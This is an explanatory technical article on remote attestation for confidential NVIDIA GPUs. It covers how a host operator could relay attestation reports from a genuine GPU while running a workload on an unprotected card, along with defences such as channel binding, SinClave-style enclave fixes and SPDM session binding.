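# Binding attestation evidence to the device that runs a workload: the relay problem for remote GPUs

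## Attestation and confidential GPUs

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone at a distance what hardware it is and what software it has started. People who rent computers rely on it because they cannot inspect the machines in person. Since 2023 it has also covered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Engineers have only partly solved the problem of making sure that the device that gives the proof is also the device that does the work.

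Suppose a company wants to run its language model on GPUs in somebody else's data centre. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has the model, so the company uploads them encrypted and holds back the decryption key. It then asks the rented machine for an attestation report, a statement of a device's identity and state that the device signs with a key held in its hardware. The company receives a valid report showing a real NVIDIA GPU with authentic firmware and its protected mode switched on, so it sends the decryption key.

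Actual deployments work in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which an outside service, the key broker, releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed the check. The design treats the cloud provider, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) as untrusted. The same approach can protect private data as well as weights. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests from its users would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, the first time Apple had extended its private cloud to another company's buildings. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list the parts on Google's side: Intel processors, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

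### Measurements, keys and nonces

An attestation report describes a device's state through measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the input changes) of firmware, software or configuration. A device takes its measurements in sequence as it starts. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of remote attestation, gives the example of a machine where code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel. The order matters because a doctored bootloader could produce a false hash of itself. By the time it runs, the code in read-only memory has already recorded the true hash and has either signed the record or stored it where the bootloader cannot change it.

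A list of hashes proves nothing until a trustworthy key signs it, since an operator could copy the right values from a manual. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at the factory, and according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes that key to software or the host system. NVIDIA has left much of what happens next undocumented. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence for the H100 GPU from driver code, intercepted messages and patents. As the GPU boots, it combines the burned-in secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive another key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. A GPU with different firmware would therefore have a different attestation key.

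The customer still has to know that this key belongs to an NVIDIA GPU and not to a program on the operator's laptop. The customer checks this with a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that each tie a public key to its holder. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain. The GPU's burned-in identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the certificate for the identity key. The other three certificates, in ascending order, are for the provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.

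Software that checks the chain must already have a trustworthy copy of the root. The tool that Gu and colleagues studied discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply an entirely false chain. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then fetches the report and compares the measurements with reference values, the correct hashes that NVIDIA publishes in signed files for its drivers and firmware. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

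The certificate chain proves who made the GPU. Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so a verifier with a list of expected devices could tell them apart, but a customer who rents capacity by the hour seldom has such a list and will accept any sound device from the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying on that policy alone. They point out that a company that checks the health of laptops before letting them onto its network may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

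A valid signature also doesn't show when a report was signed, so an operator could save a report from last month, when the GPU was in order, and present it today. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before, and the device includes the number in what it signs. Birkholz and colleagues note that this proves only that the signature was made after the nonce, while the measurements it covers may date from start-up, long before. The nonce doesn't show which device signed, because any genuine GPU that receives it can sign a report containing it.

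Birkholz and colleagues also supply the standard names for the parties. The attester is the device that produces the report, which they call evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against the certificate chain and the reference values. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, and in the example above it is the company with the decryption key. One organisation can fill two of these roles. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it to the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. NVIDIA runs a public verifier, and its customers can also run one inside their own virtual machine. In every case, the evidence starts on equipment that the operator controls.

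### Why a confidential GPU needs a confidential VM

A cloud customer normally rents a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read all of a VM's memory. A confidential VM prevents this with a processor feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary key and encrypts the VM's memory as data leaves the chip, so whoever controls the host sees only ciphertext. The processor also signs a report, called the CPU report, on the state in which the VM started.

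This protection covers only the processor and the VM's private memory. That does little harm for disks and network cards, which only store or carry data that software in the VM can encrypt first. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while it works, as Gu and colleagues stress. On an ordinary GPU, a host administrator can read that memory freely.

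A confidential GPU puts a firewall around a protected region of its memory and hides most of its control registers, the internal settings and status values a host normally uses to manage the device. Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 hides these registers by reading its whole 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million reads, with the protected mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 fields still exposed a value. NVIDIA does not publish what those fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain why they must stay readable.

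Data is encrypted when it crosses the PCIe bus, the connection between processor and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, identify the cipher as 256-bit AES-GCM, with a counter that advances with every message so that replayed messages are rejected. The encrypted data passes through a "bounce buffer", a region of memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues found that some of the metadata around the driver's commands is unencrypted in this buffer, which reveals something about what the GPU is doing, though not the contents of the commands.

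Even with these protections, the GPU depends on the VM, because the driver that gives it work runs on the CPU inside the VM. When the VM starts, the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect their traffic. So the VM holds those keys, and it holds the data before the GPU does. If the driver ran in an ordinary VM, the operator could copy the weights from the VM's memory before they reached the GPU, even if the GPU itself were fully protected. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service verifies reports from both CPUs and GPUs, therefore warns that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment, though it still offers GPU-only attestation.

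According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU boots in its protected mode, the driver sets up an encrypted session with it, attestation follows, and programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up, which keeps it from slowing down individual requests. The company therefore relies on that single exchange for everything it sends over the following days.

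### The links between client and GPU

The company's data passes from its own computer, the client, over the internet to the confidential VM, and then over the bus to the GPU. The CPU and the GPU each provide a report, but neither report covers the whole route. An operator might make a substitution at any of four links among the hardware and the reports.

| Link | What the customer takes for granted | What the operator would try to substitute |
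|---|---|---|
| Client to confidential VM | The encrypted connection ends inside the VM whose report the client checked | A program of the operator's own, which answers the client and borrows a report from a real confidential VM |
| CPU report to GPU report | The VM and the GPU in the two reports work together | A GPU report from another computer, next to an honest CPU report |
| GPU to confidential VM | The GPU that signed the report is the one to which the driver sends work | An unprotected GPU for the work, and a protected one for the signature |
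| Machine to owner or place | The machine stands in the data centre of the provider the customer chose | A genuine machine in a room where the operator can open the case |

Some links are harder to substitute than others because the cryptography described above already hinders it, especially the session between driver and GPU. But the customer cannot assume that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. In Intel's documented architecture, the GPU may be "local or remote", as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU, and the client software collects evidence from the VM and the GPU independently. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a CPU report certifies the processor's model, its microcode and the VM's state at launch, but contains no evidence of where the processor is installed.

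### The host operator as adversary

The adversary is the host operator, meaning whoever controls the physical machine and its system software. This could be the cloud company, a corrupt administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host. NVIDIA's protected mode is meant to withstand this adversary. According to Gu and colleagues, the operator controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, and can watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU. The operator can also load new firmware onto the GPU, move GPUs from one confidential VM to another, or remove a card from the machine. The protected mode does not stop an operator from switching the service off, and NVIDIA does not promise that it withstands sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

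In the relay problem, the operator also has access to a genuine protected GPU somewhere else. This assumption is easy to satisfy, since a provider with a mixed fleet already owns such a GPU and anyone else can rent one. The operator then does not need to forge anything. In a relay attack, it forwards the customer's nonce to the protected GPU, returns the fresh and valid report, and runs the job on an unprotected card where it can read everything. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who obtains a real report from their own genuine machine and passes it off as another organisation's by presenting that organisation's published certificates alongside it.

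So there are two claims here that are easy to run together:

- "A genuine device is in state S."
- "The device handling my data is in state S."

Measurements, certificates and the nonce support the claim about a genuine device. NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation services states roughly this, that attestation proves the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The company in the example sent its key because it believed the claim about its own data. That claim also requires the device that signed the report to be the one that will do the work, which neither the signature nor the nonce establishes.

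RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) requires any attestation system to tie evidence securely to the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick the verifier with claims from a different, more trustworthy environment. It prescribes no protocol for doing so and leaves that work to whoever builds the system. Apple does it partly outside the attestation reports. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that serves its private cloud, and where a compromised component could leak user data, it bases the attestation of its software on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

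## How a relay attack works

The simplest relay involves three machines. A company rents a server and runs a verifier on its own computer, which in this example checks only the GPU report. The rented server contains GPU X, which runs without protection, and the host operator controls all of the server's software. A third machine, located elsewhere, contains GPU Y, a genuine and properly working confidential GPU that the operator owns or rents.

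Write an attestation report as

Sign_AK(n, m, x)

where AK is the attestation key of the GPU that signs, n is the nonce, m the measurements, and x any further value that the signature ties to them, such as the hash of another key. In this example x is empty.

### One nonce, two GPUs

1. The verifier draws a new random number n and sends it to the rented server with a request for a GPU report.
2. The operator's program on the server forwards n to the machine that holds Y. It asks X for nothing.
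3. Software on that machine passes n to Y, and Y signs Sign_AK(n, m, x) with its own attestation key. The software sends back the report and Y's certificate chain.
4. The operator's program hands both to the verifier unchanged.
5. The verifier finds nothing wrong, and the company releases its decryption key to the server.
6. The operator's program decrypts the weights and loads them onto X, where the operator can read them.

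The operator can get Y to sign the company's nonce without breaking into anything. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives customers one command that collects a GPU's evidence for any 32-byte nonce they supply and saves it to a file, and another that checks the file later. An operator who rents such a VM is its legitimate user, so they can enter the company's nonce and copy the file out.

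NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that NVIDIA's verification software returns. For the relayed report, the main ones come out like this:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates are valid, unexpired and not revoked | Pass | Y is an NVIDIA GPU in good standing |
| Firmware identity in the certificate matches the report | Pass | Both come from Y |
| Signature on the report is correct | Pass | Y signed it |
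| Nonce in the report matches the one sent | Pass | The operator forwarded n |
| Measurements match the reference values | Pass | Y runs authentic firmware |
| Secure boot is on and debugging is off | Pass | That is Y's real state |
| Hardware model and unique identifier | No alarm | The model is the expected one, and the identifier is Y's |

Only the identifier bears any trace of the substitution, and the company has no list of expected GPUs to compare it with.

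Once these checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU into a "ready" state, as Gu and colleagues describe. A GPU in protected mode blocks programs until then, but X isn't in protected mode, so the block doesn't affect it.

The attack works because the operator supplies everything between the verifier and the two GPUs. NVIDIA's verifier fetches the report through a driver library, and Google Cloud describes the official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU. An honest driver inside a confidential VM would request a report directly from its GPU, but the company in this example has no evidence that such a driver exists.

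### What a valid signature proves

The verifier can infer from a valid Sign_AK(n, m, x) that whoever holds AK signed these three values together, after the verifier chose n. If NVIDIA has certified only the keys of real GPUs and AK has never left its chip, the verifier also knows that some genuine GPU with recorded measurements m received n and x and signed them within the last few moments.

The GPU would produce the same signature whether it got n from the company or from a stranger, and whether or not it will ever receive the company's data.

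Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF's) work on remote attestation, asks designers to state which level of authentication they reach. The lowest is aliveness, which usually means only that the other party has taken part in the protocol. Agreement also requires that the other party took part in a run with this particular verifier and that the two hold the same values for it. Injective agreement further requires each run on one side to match a different run on the other. The relayed report gives the company recent aliveness for Y, but to send its key safely, the company needs agreement with whatever is at the other end of its connection.

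### Relay, replay and forgery

Sardar distinguishes replay, which reuses an old report from the same attester, from relay, which uses a report from a different attester. Designers sometimes leave out the nonce, a random value from the client that stops replay. Meta built a service that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, and the security firm Trail of Bits audited it. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the server's reports contained no timestamp or nonce. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once and took its report and the keys of its encrypted connection could have run a fake server anywhere and shown clients the same report indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by putting a random number from each client's connection into the report.

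In a forgery, the attacker signs the report without the device, usually after extracting the attestation key (AK) from a chip. They can then sign any nonce with any measurements, so the nonce doesn't prevent forgery, and the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer to revoke the key. Sardar also describes diversion, in which an attacker who has the AK of any one machine redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine.

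A relay attack works without an old report or a stolen attestation key. Y, the GPU that signs the report, keeps its key and runs authentic firmware, and the signature is seconds old. The report's contents are true, so stricter checks on them don't help.

### The cuckoo attack

The relay is best known as the cuckoo attack, a name Parno introduced in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). The paper is about Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in ordinary PCs. A TPM keeps measurements of the software that the PC has started and signs them together with a nonce, much as a GPU does. The manufacturer certifies that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

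In Parno's example, Alice wants to know whether she can safely type a password into a computer, C. She carries a trusted phone or USB fob that can check the report from the computer's TPM. Malware on C forwards the fob's messages to another machine, M, which the attacker physically controls. M's TPM signs an accurate report that M has loaded trusted software. The fob accepts the report, Alice types her password, and the malware on C records it. Parno calls this a cuckoo attack because the attacker substitutes their own TPM for Alice's, as a cuckoo replaces another bird's egg with its own.

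To find exactly where Alice's reasoning goes wrong, he wrote it out in predicate logic. His model has six axioms, for any person p, computer c and TPM t:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c) | If a trusted person vouches that a computer is physically secure, it is |
| 2. On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically insecure computer is untrustworthy |
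| 3. On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy |
| 4. On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c) | A trustworthy TPM makes its computer trustworthy |
| 5. On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c) | An untrustworthy TPM makes its computer untrustworthy |
| 6. CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c) | If a computer reports that a TPM is installed in it, it is |

Alice trusts herself and vouches for C, so C is physically secure by axiom 1. The malware makes C report that it contains the attacker's chip, TPM_M. By axiom 6, this report implies On(TPM_M, C). TPM_M is therefore trustworthy by axiom 3, and so is C by axiom 4.

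But TPM_M is actually on M, which is not physically secure, so TPM_M is untrustworthy by axiom 2. Since On(TPM_M, C) still holds, C is also untrustworthy by axiom 5, so the model implies that C is both trustworthy and untrustworthy.

Parno blames axiom 6, which accepts a possibly compromised computer's claim about which chip it contains. The company with the rented server relied on the same rule when it took a report delivered by the server as a report about a GPU in the server. The company is in one way worse off than Alice, because its reasoning produces no contradiction to expose the false premise. Confidential GPUs are supposed to be trustworthy even at an operator's site, so axioms 2 and 3 would have to be replaced by a rule that a genuine GPU in the right state can be trusted. Y satisfies that rule, so the company reaches a false conclusion.

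### Parno's remedies

Cutting the computer off from the network would stop the malware from reaching M, so Parno considered having the fob plug into the Ethernet socket and jam the wireless connection. He also considered timing the reply, but a TPM of the day took half a second or more to sign, which could hide the delay added by a relay. Neither measure would have been enough, because the attacker physically has TPM_M and can extract its private key. The attacker can then give the malware that key, the certificate and a list of good measurements. With these, the malware can imitate TPM_M without a network, so the attack becomes a forgery instead of a relay. None of the six axioms concerns the network, so removing it can't repair them.

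Removing the malware first is circular, because Alice wanted the TPM's report so she could find out whether there was malware. A system called Pioneer is meant to avoid this problem by timing computations that malware could not imitate at full speed. But it requires cutting off the network and having detailed hardware knowledge that Alice is unlikely to have.

The remaining option is to repair axiom 6, so that On(t, c) follows from something the malware doesn't control. Parno thought the most secure way to do this would be a dedicated port on the computer, wired straight to the TPM, but introducing it would take the whole industry. Existing ports such as USB won't work, because software sets up the path from them to the TPM and malware can alter it. A special button that starts a trusted program would work only if Alice pressed it before plugging in her fob, and the fob can't tell whether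 she did.

The other way is for someone Alice trusts to tell her which key belongs to the TPM in this computer. The manufacturer could print a hash of the key on the case, as a barcode or a string of characters. Parno preferred the string among the solutions that companies could plausibly deploy, even though Alice would have to copy it correctly. A third party could instead issue a certificate tying the TPM to a particular machine, but it would have to establish which TPM was in which machine, which is the original problem. Parno found none of the remedies available at the time fully satisfactory and left the question open.

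Most of them also assume that the user is standing next to the computer. A company that rents a GPU in a distant data centre can't plug in a fob or read a label on the case. A certificate from a third party could still help it check who owns the machine.

Later work on TPMs separated two questions that the example of Alice's fob treats as one. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal that first uses ordinary remote attestation to check existence, meaning that a genuine module answers. It then checks residence, meaning that the module is in this specific device. The relayed GPU report passes the existence check but provides no evidence of residence.

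*PRA-TLS* (2026) checks residence with cryptography instead of a label. It applies to a CPU where one program produces the report and a separate protected application talks to the client. A protected component beside the report program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that the processor derives for it. If the application is on the same machine and uses the same derivation conditions, it derives the same key and decrypts the nonce. If an attacker has sent the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This works because the component and the application run on the same processor. A CPU and a GPU are separate chips, so they would first have to agree on a secret, and the verifier would need to know that they had.

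### Tying the report to the connection

Goldman, Perez and Sailer at IBM described the relay two years before Parno, in a case closer to cloud computing. In *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (2006), a client opens an encrypted connection to a web server and requests a TPM report through it. The server is compromised, so it forwards the request to a healthy server and returns that server's report. The client has checked a server's identity and a computer's state, but "the two parts may come from different servers". Sending the request through the encrypted connection doesn't help, because the compromised server is at the other end.

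The same flaw appeared earlier in login protocols. In *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002) found that when an old login protocol ran inside an encrypted tunnel, its messages didn't depend on whether there was a tunnel. An attacker could therefore open a tunnel to the server and pass a victim's login through it. To prevent this, they proposed cryptographically binding the login to the tunnel.

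This remedy is usually called channel binding. According to the IETF's *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels*, it lets an application establish that the two ends of a secure channel are the same two parties that authenticate each other at a higher layer. For attestation, Goldman and colleagues had the server's public key or certificate measured into the state that the TPM signs. If a compromised server forwards the request, the returned report contains the healthy server's key, and the client sees that it doesn't match the key used for the connection.

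Newer designs usually put the key's hash in x. Suppose the other end of the client's connection uses a key pair with public half P and private half S, and x is the hash of P. The client can then reason as follows:

1. The signature is valid, so an environment with measurements m produced a report containing x.
2. x equals the hash of the public key on the client's connection, so that environment vouched for this key.
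3. The connection's opening handshake proved that the other end holds S.
4. S exists only inside that environment, so the other end is that environment.

The conclusion depends on three conditions. The value x must commit to a key in use on the current channel. The corresponding private key must exist only inside the attested environment. Only trusted code may choose x, since otherwise the signature doesn't show that trusted code vouched for the key. The same conditions apply between a client and a confidential VM and between a driver and a GPU, and an operator who can break any one of them can relay evidence again.

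### When x doesn't commit to the channel's key

A relay attack is simplest when x is empty, as with GPU Y. It can also work when x contains only the random numbers that the client and server exchange unencrypted at the start of a connection. An operator in the middle can copy those numbers from its connection with the client into a second connection with a genuine server, which then signs the values the client expects.

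Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, prevent relaying by including in the report a hash that covers the connection's secret, which the two ends agree on anew for each connection. An operator in the middle has to run one connection to the client and another to the real server. It can't predict the random values that the client and server contribute, so the two connections end up with different secrets, and the client finds that the hash in the report doesn't match its own. The number that Meta added to its WhatsApp reports is not secret. It makes each report fresh, but for new protocols Trail of Bits recommends signing a value derived from the record of the whole handshake.

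### When the private key gets out

Now suppose x is the hash of P, chosen by honest code in a confidential VM, but the operator has a copy of S. S might have leaked through a bug, or the cloud provider's equipment might routinely handle it. The operator sets up a fake server with S and forwards the client's nonce to the real VM. The VM's report contains the hash of P, which matches the connection, so the client sends its data to the fake server. Weinhold and colleagues point out that the client is then trusting the cloud provider for the validity of the reports, which it adopted confidential computing to avoid.

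Goldman and colleagues tried to protect against theft of the connection's private key by proposing an extra certificate that ties the server's domain name to its TPM's attestation key. They argued that a thief with the private key would not have the attestation key, so a report from the thief's own TPM would not match the certificate. Weinhold and colleagues object that the thief can present the same certificate and relay a report from the original server, which does match. The objection looks right, because the certificate is the same for every connection and so can't show that a particular connection ends at the original server.

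Attested TLS combines encrypted web connections with attestation. The IETF's current draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), requires evidence about the security of both the signing key and the platform that hosts it, so that the client can confirm the key is inside the attested environment.

### When the operator chooses x

A client can only infer from the measurements that S has stayed inside the VM. This relies on the code with hash m generating its own key pair, keeping the private half and putting only its own public key into x. The inference fails if the operator can get that code to sign a value the operator chooses.

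Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) showed in *SinClave* how to do this on Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single program in a region of memory called an enclave. As in TDX, the software inside can fill a report data field, which serves as x. The attack works because the measurement covers what the enclave contains at the start but not what it loads afterwards. It doesn't steal keys or exploit a flaw in the processor.

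The first target was SCONE, a framework for running ordinary programs in enclaves. In SCONE, all Python programs that use the same interpreter have the same measurement, because the program itself sits in an encrypted file system that the enclave opens after it is measured. The attacker starts the user's trusted Python enclave with a different configuration that makes it run a small "report server". This program accepts any value over the network and returns a genuine report with that value in the report data field.

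Next the attacker starts an impersonator outside any enclave and connects it to the service that holds the user's secrets, using a key pair the attacker made. When the service requests a report, the impersonator sends the hash of its own public key to the report server and gets back a report containing that hash. The signature is valid, the measurement is the expected one and the key matches the connection, so the service releases the user's configuration, including the key to the encrypted files. The impersonator took 75 lines of code, and the report server took 33 lines of Python and 76 of C. Gregor and colleagues used the same attack on NodeJS programs in SCONE and on a second framework, SGX-LKL, which had extra restrictions meant to ensure that only the user could configure an enclave.

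Having the enclave record in x whether it has already been configured does not prevent the attack, because an attacker who controls x can write "not configured" there. Gregor and colleagues argue that only the fields the hardware fills in can be trusted against this attacker, so their solution moves the distinguishing mark from x to m. Before each start, the verifier issues a random token. The host adds a page to the enclave containing this token and the verifier's identity, and the processor measures the page along with everything else. Each enclave therefore has a unique measurement, which the verifier can calculate in advance by resuming the hash of the original enclave from a saved point. The verifier accepts each token once, and the enclave takes its configuration only from the verifier named in the page. An attacker can still start an enclave with their own configuration, but its measurement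 will not match the one the verifier expects.

Issuing the page added about 26 milliseconds to each enclave's start. The slowdown for whole programs was 1.03 percent for a simple Python application, 2.49 percent for image classification and 13.2 percent for training a small image model in PyTorch. Gregor and colleagues call this overhead negligible, which understates the PyTorch slowdown.

They tested the defence only on SGX, though they expect it to extend to confidential VMs. They warn that TDX and AMD's equivalent also measure only what happens at boot, not what a VM loads later. TDX does let software in the VM add to the record, and Google Cloud notes that users can extend one of its measurement registers themselves. That helps only if trusted code records each new file before using it.

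The WhatsApp audit found the same kind of gap in a confidential VM. After the measurement, Meta's system read a configuration file containing environment variables. An insider could have set LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts, and so run hostile code under a valid report. Such code can read messages directly and request reports with any x. Meta now restricts the characters that these variables may contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

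## The GPU's report and its session with the confidential VM

A client can tie a CPU report to its own connection because software in the confidential VM chooses part of what the CPU signs. The VM must also protect its connection to the GPU, which runs over a bus that the host operator can read and alter. NVIDIA's driver encrypts that traffic with keys it negotiates with the GPU at start-up. If the GPU's signature also covered something unique to those keys, a report from GPU Y could not stand in for one from GPU X.

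### From reset to an encrypted session

According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), the host operator starts the sequence by using the hypervisor to switch on the GPU's protected mode, either over the bus or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for administering the machine. The change takes effect when the GPU resets. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has erased what the last user left there. The firmware then sets up the firewall.

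The GPU contains several small processors of its own, which start one after another. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the Foundation Security Processor, which boots from read-only memory and has to establish trust before any other firmware runs. On some boards a separate chip also checks this processor's firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, starts next, and then a security processor called SEC2. Gu and colleagues took this order from a post by an NVIDIA engineer and traced how the GSP starts by following the driver's code:

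1. The driver unpacks two firmware images for the GSP and places them in memory that the GPU can read.
2. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address of the smaller image, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies that image into the GPU, verifies its signature and starts it.
4. The smaller image copies in the larger one, the GPU's resource manager, and verifies that too.
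5. The GSP runs the resource manager, which handles the driver's commands from then on.

The VM supplies part of the GPU's firmware each time the GPU starts. The signature checks prevent an operator from making the GPU run firmware that NVIDIA did not sign. They don't rule out an old signed version with a known flaw, so the user also has to check the measurements.

During this start-up the driver also opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which a device proves its identity, reports measurements and sets up session keys. The driver acts as the "requester" and a program on the GSP as the "responder". They agree on a version, capabilities and algorithms, and then the driver fetches the GPU's certificates. The two then perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret.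 Someone who sees only the public values can't work out that secret.

The code for this is in the *SPDM Object Module*, part of NVIDIA's open-source driver. A version from 2024 allows one session at a time and accepts only sessions that start with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, not a pre-shared key. The driver can read the resulting master secret once, and the module then erases it from the session's memory.

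From the master secret the driver and the GPU derive the keys for their traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of them on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies, memory transfers through the GSP, reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Data and signed commands from the CPU, including commands to erase memory |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Bulk data such as model weights, with separate keys for each direction and for user programs and the kernel |

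*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100 GPUs in Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS, reached the same total. It found 112 key slots in the driver's store, 44 of them in use. The driver derives the keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many independent keys.

The session makes it hard to swap GPUs after start-up. The operator can detach a card or reassign it to another VM at any time, but a substitute card would lack the session keys and could not decrypt what the driver sends. Moving the original card doesn't help either because, according to Nertney, the keys disappear when the GPU resets or the VM shuts down. An operator who wants the data therefore has to interfere no later than the handshake or compromise the software in the VM that holds the keys.

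Once the session is open, the driver can fetch the GPU's report. After a verifier checks the report, someone switches the GPU to its READY state so that it accepts programs.

### What the GPU signs

Each report depends on two private keys, the device identity key in the chip's fuses and the attestation key that the GPU derives when it starts. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys every other copy of the private identity key during manufacture. The GPU recomputes the attestation key deterministically at each full reset, so it should get the same key every time if its firmware is unchanged. If GPU Y serves an honest customer on Monday and an attacker on Tuesday, the same key signs both of their reports. The key can identify the chip and its firmware, but not a particular session or user.

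Of the five certificates in the chain, the GPU supplies only the two for these keys, and the driver supplies the other three.

Gu and colleagues extracted reports from an H100 and found 64 measurement records in each. A record contains the measurement's format, its size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to find the files of correct hashes to compare against. An uncompromised GPU can still fail the comparison. Google Cloud warns customers that record 9 sometimes doesn't match, and that fully stopping and restarting the VM fixes this but rebooting from inside the VM does not.

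The signed report also contains the nonce, which in the procedure Nertney describes is a random number of at least 128 bits generated by NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's remote verifier stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, and rejects a second request with the same pair. Each server instance has a record of only the requests it handled. These measures do not hinder a relay, because the company's nonce has not been used with GPU Y before.

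Programs request a report from an NVIDIA GPU by calling *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_conf_compute_gpu_attestation_report*, which takes only two arguments, the GPU and the nonce. By contrast, an Intel TDX report has 64 bytes that software in the VM can fill as it likes. In the notation Sign_AK(n, m, x), the GPU's caller chooses n but cannot supply x.

NVIDIA's list of the results that its verifier returns gives a good idea of what an outsider can learn from a GPU report. It has no entry for any of the following:

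- the confidential VM that is using the GPU, or the processor beside it
- the SPDM session, whether by its number, its Diffie-Hellman values or a hash of its master secret
- the code of the kernel driver
- whether the GPU is in the READY state

Two entries do concern the GPU's surroundings. One, which is optional, gives the GPU's links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect several GPUs in a server. These links could help establish which GPUs belong together, but they don't identify the VM. The other, in an older version of the list, compares the driver version in the report with the version on the system. GPU Y would pass if its owner had installed the same driver version.

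Sending the GPU a nonce that contains a hash covering the session is not, on its own, a substitute for x, because channel binding requires that only trusted code choose the value. The GPU signs whatever nonce its driver passes on, and the operator can pass any nonce to GPU Y. The hash is useful only if other evidence shows which software put it in the nonce. Merging the GPU's result with the CPU report is an attempt to supply that evidence.

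### Whether one GPU is behind both keys

The session keys protect the customer's data, and the attestation key signs the report. Suppose the driver in the VM is honest and the operator controls the bus. The operator wants the driver to open its session with the operator's own program, then accept GPU Y's report as if it came from the other end of that session. Whether this works depends on which key authenticates the session.

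In SPDM, a standard published by the industry body DMTF, a device can hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. The requester picks a slot for the key exchange, and the device signs the record of the exchange, including both Diffie-Hellman values, with the private key for the chain in that slot. By checking the signature, the requester learns that it shares a secret with the holder of that key. When the requester later asks for signed measurements, it picks a slot again. The device then signs the request and its answer, including the nonce, but not the session's key exchange. The link between the session and the report is therefore indirect. It holds if both signatures come from the same key, or from keys that lead back to the same device identity, and if someone checks that they do.

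SPDM also offers a more direct link. The requester can ask the device to include a hash of its measurements in the signed key-exchange reply, so that the session starts with a statement of the device's state. NVIDIA's driver explicitly requests no such hash.

NVIDIA's descriptions are vague about how the attestation report is tied to the session. Nertney writes that establishing the secure session has two parts, a Diffie-Hellman exchange and the retrieval of the attestation report, and concludes that once both are complete, the user has a trusted device and a secure channel. He does not mention a signature or comparison that connects the exchange to the report.

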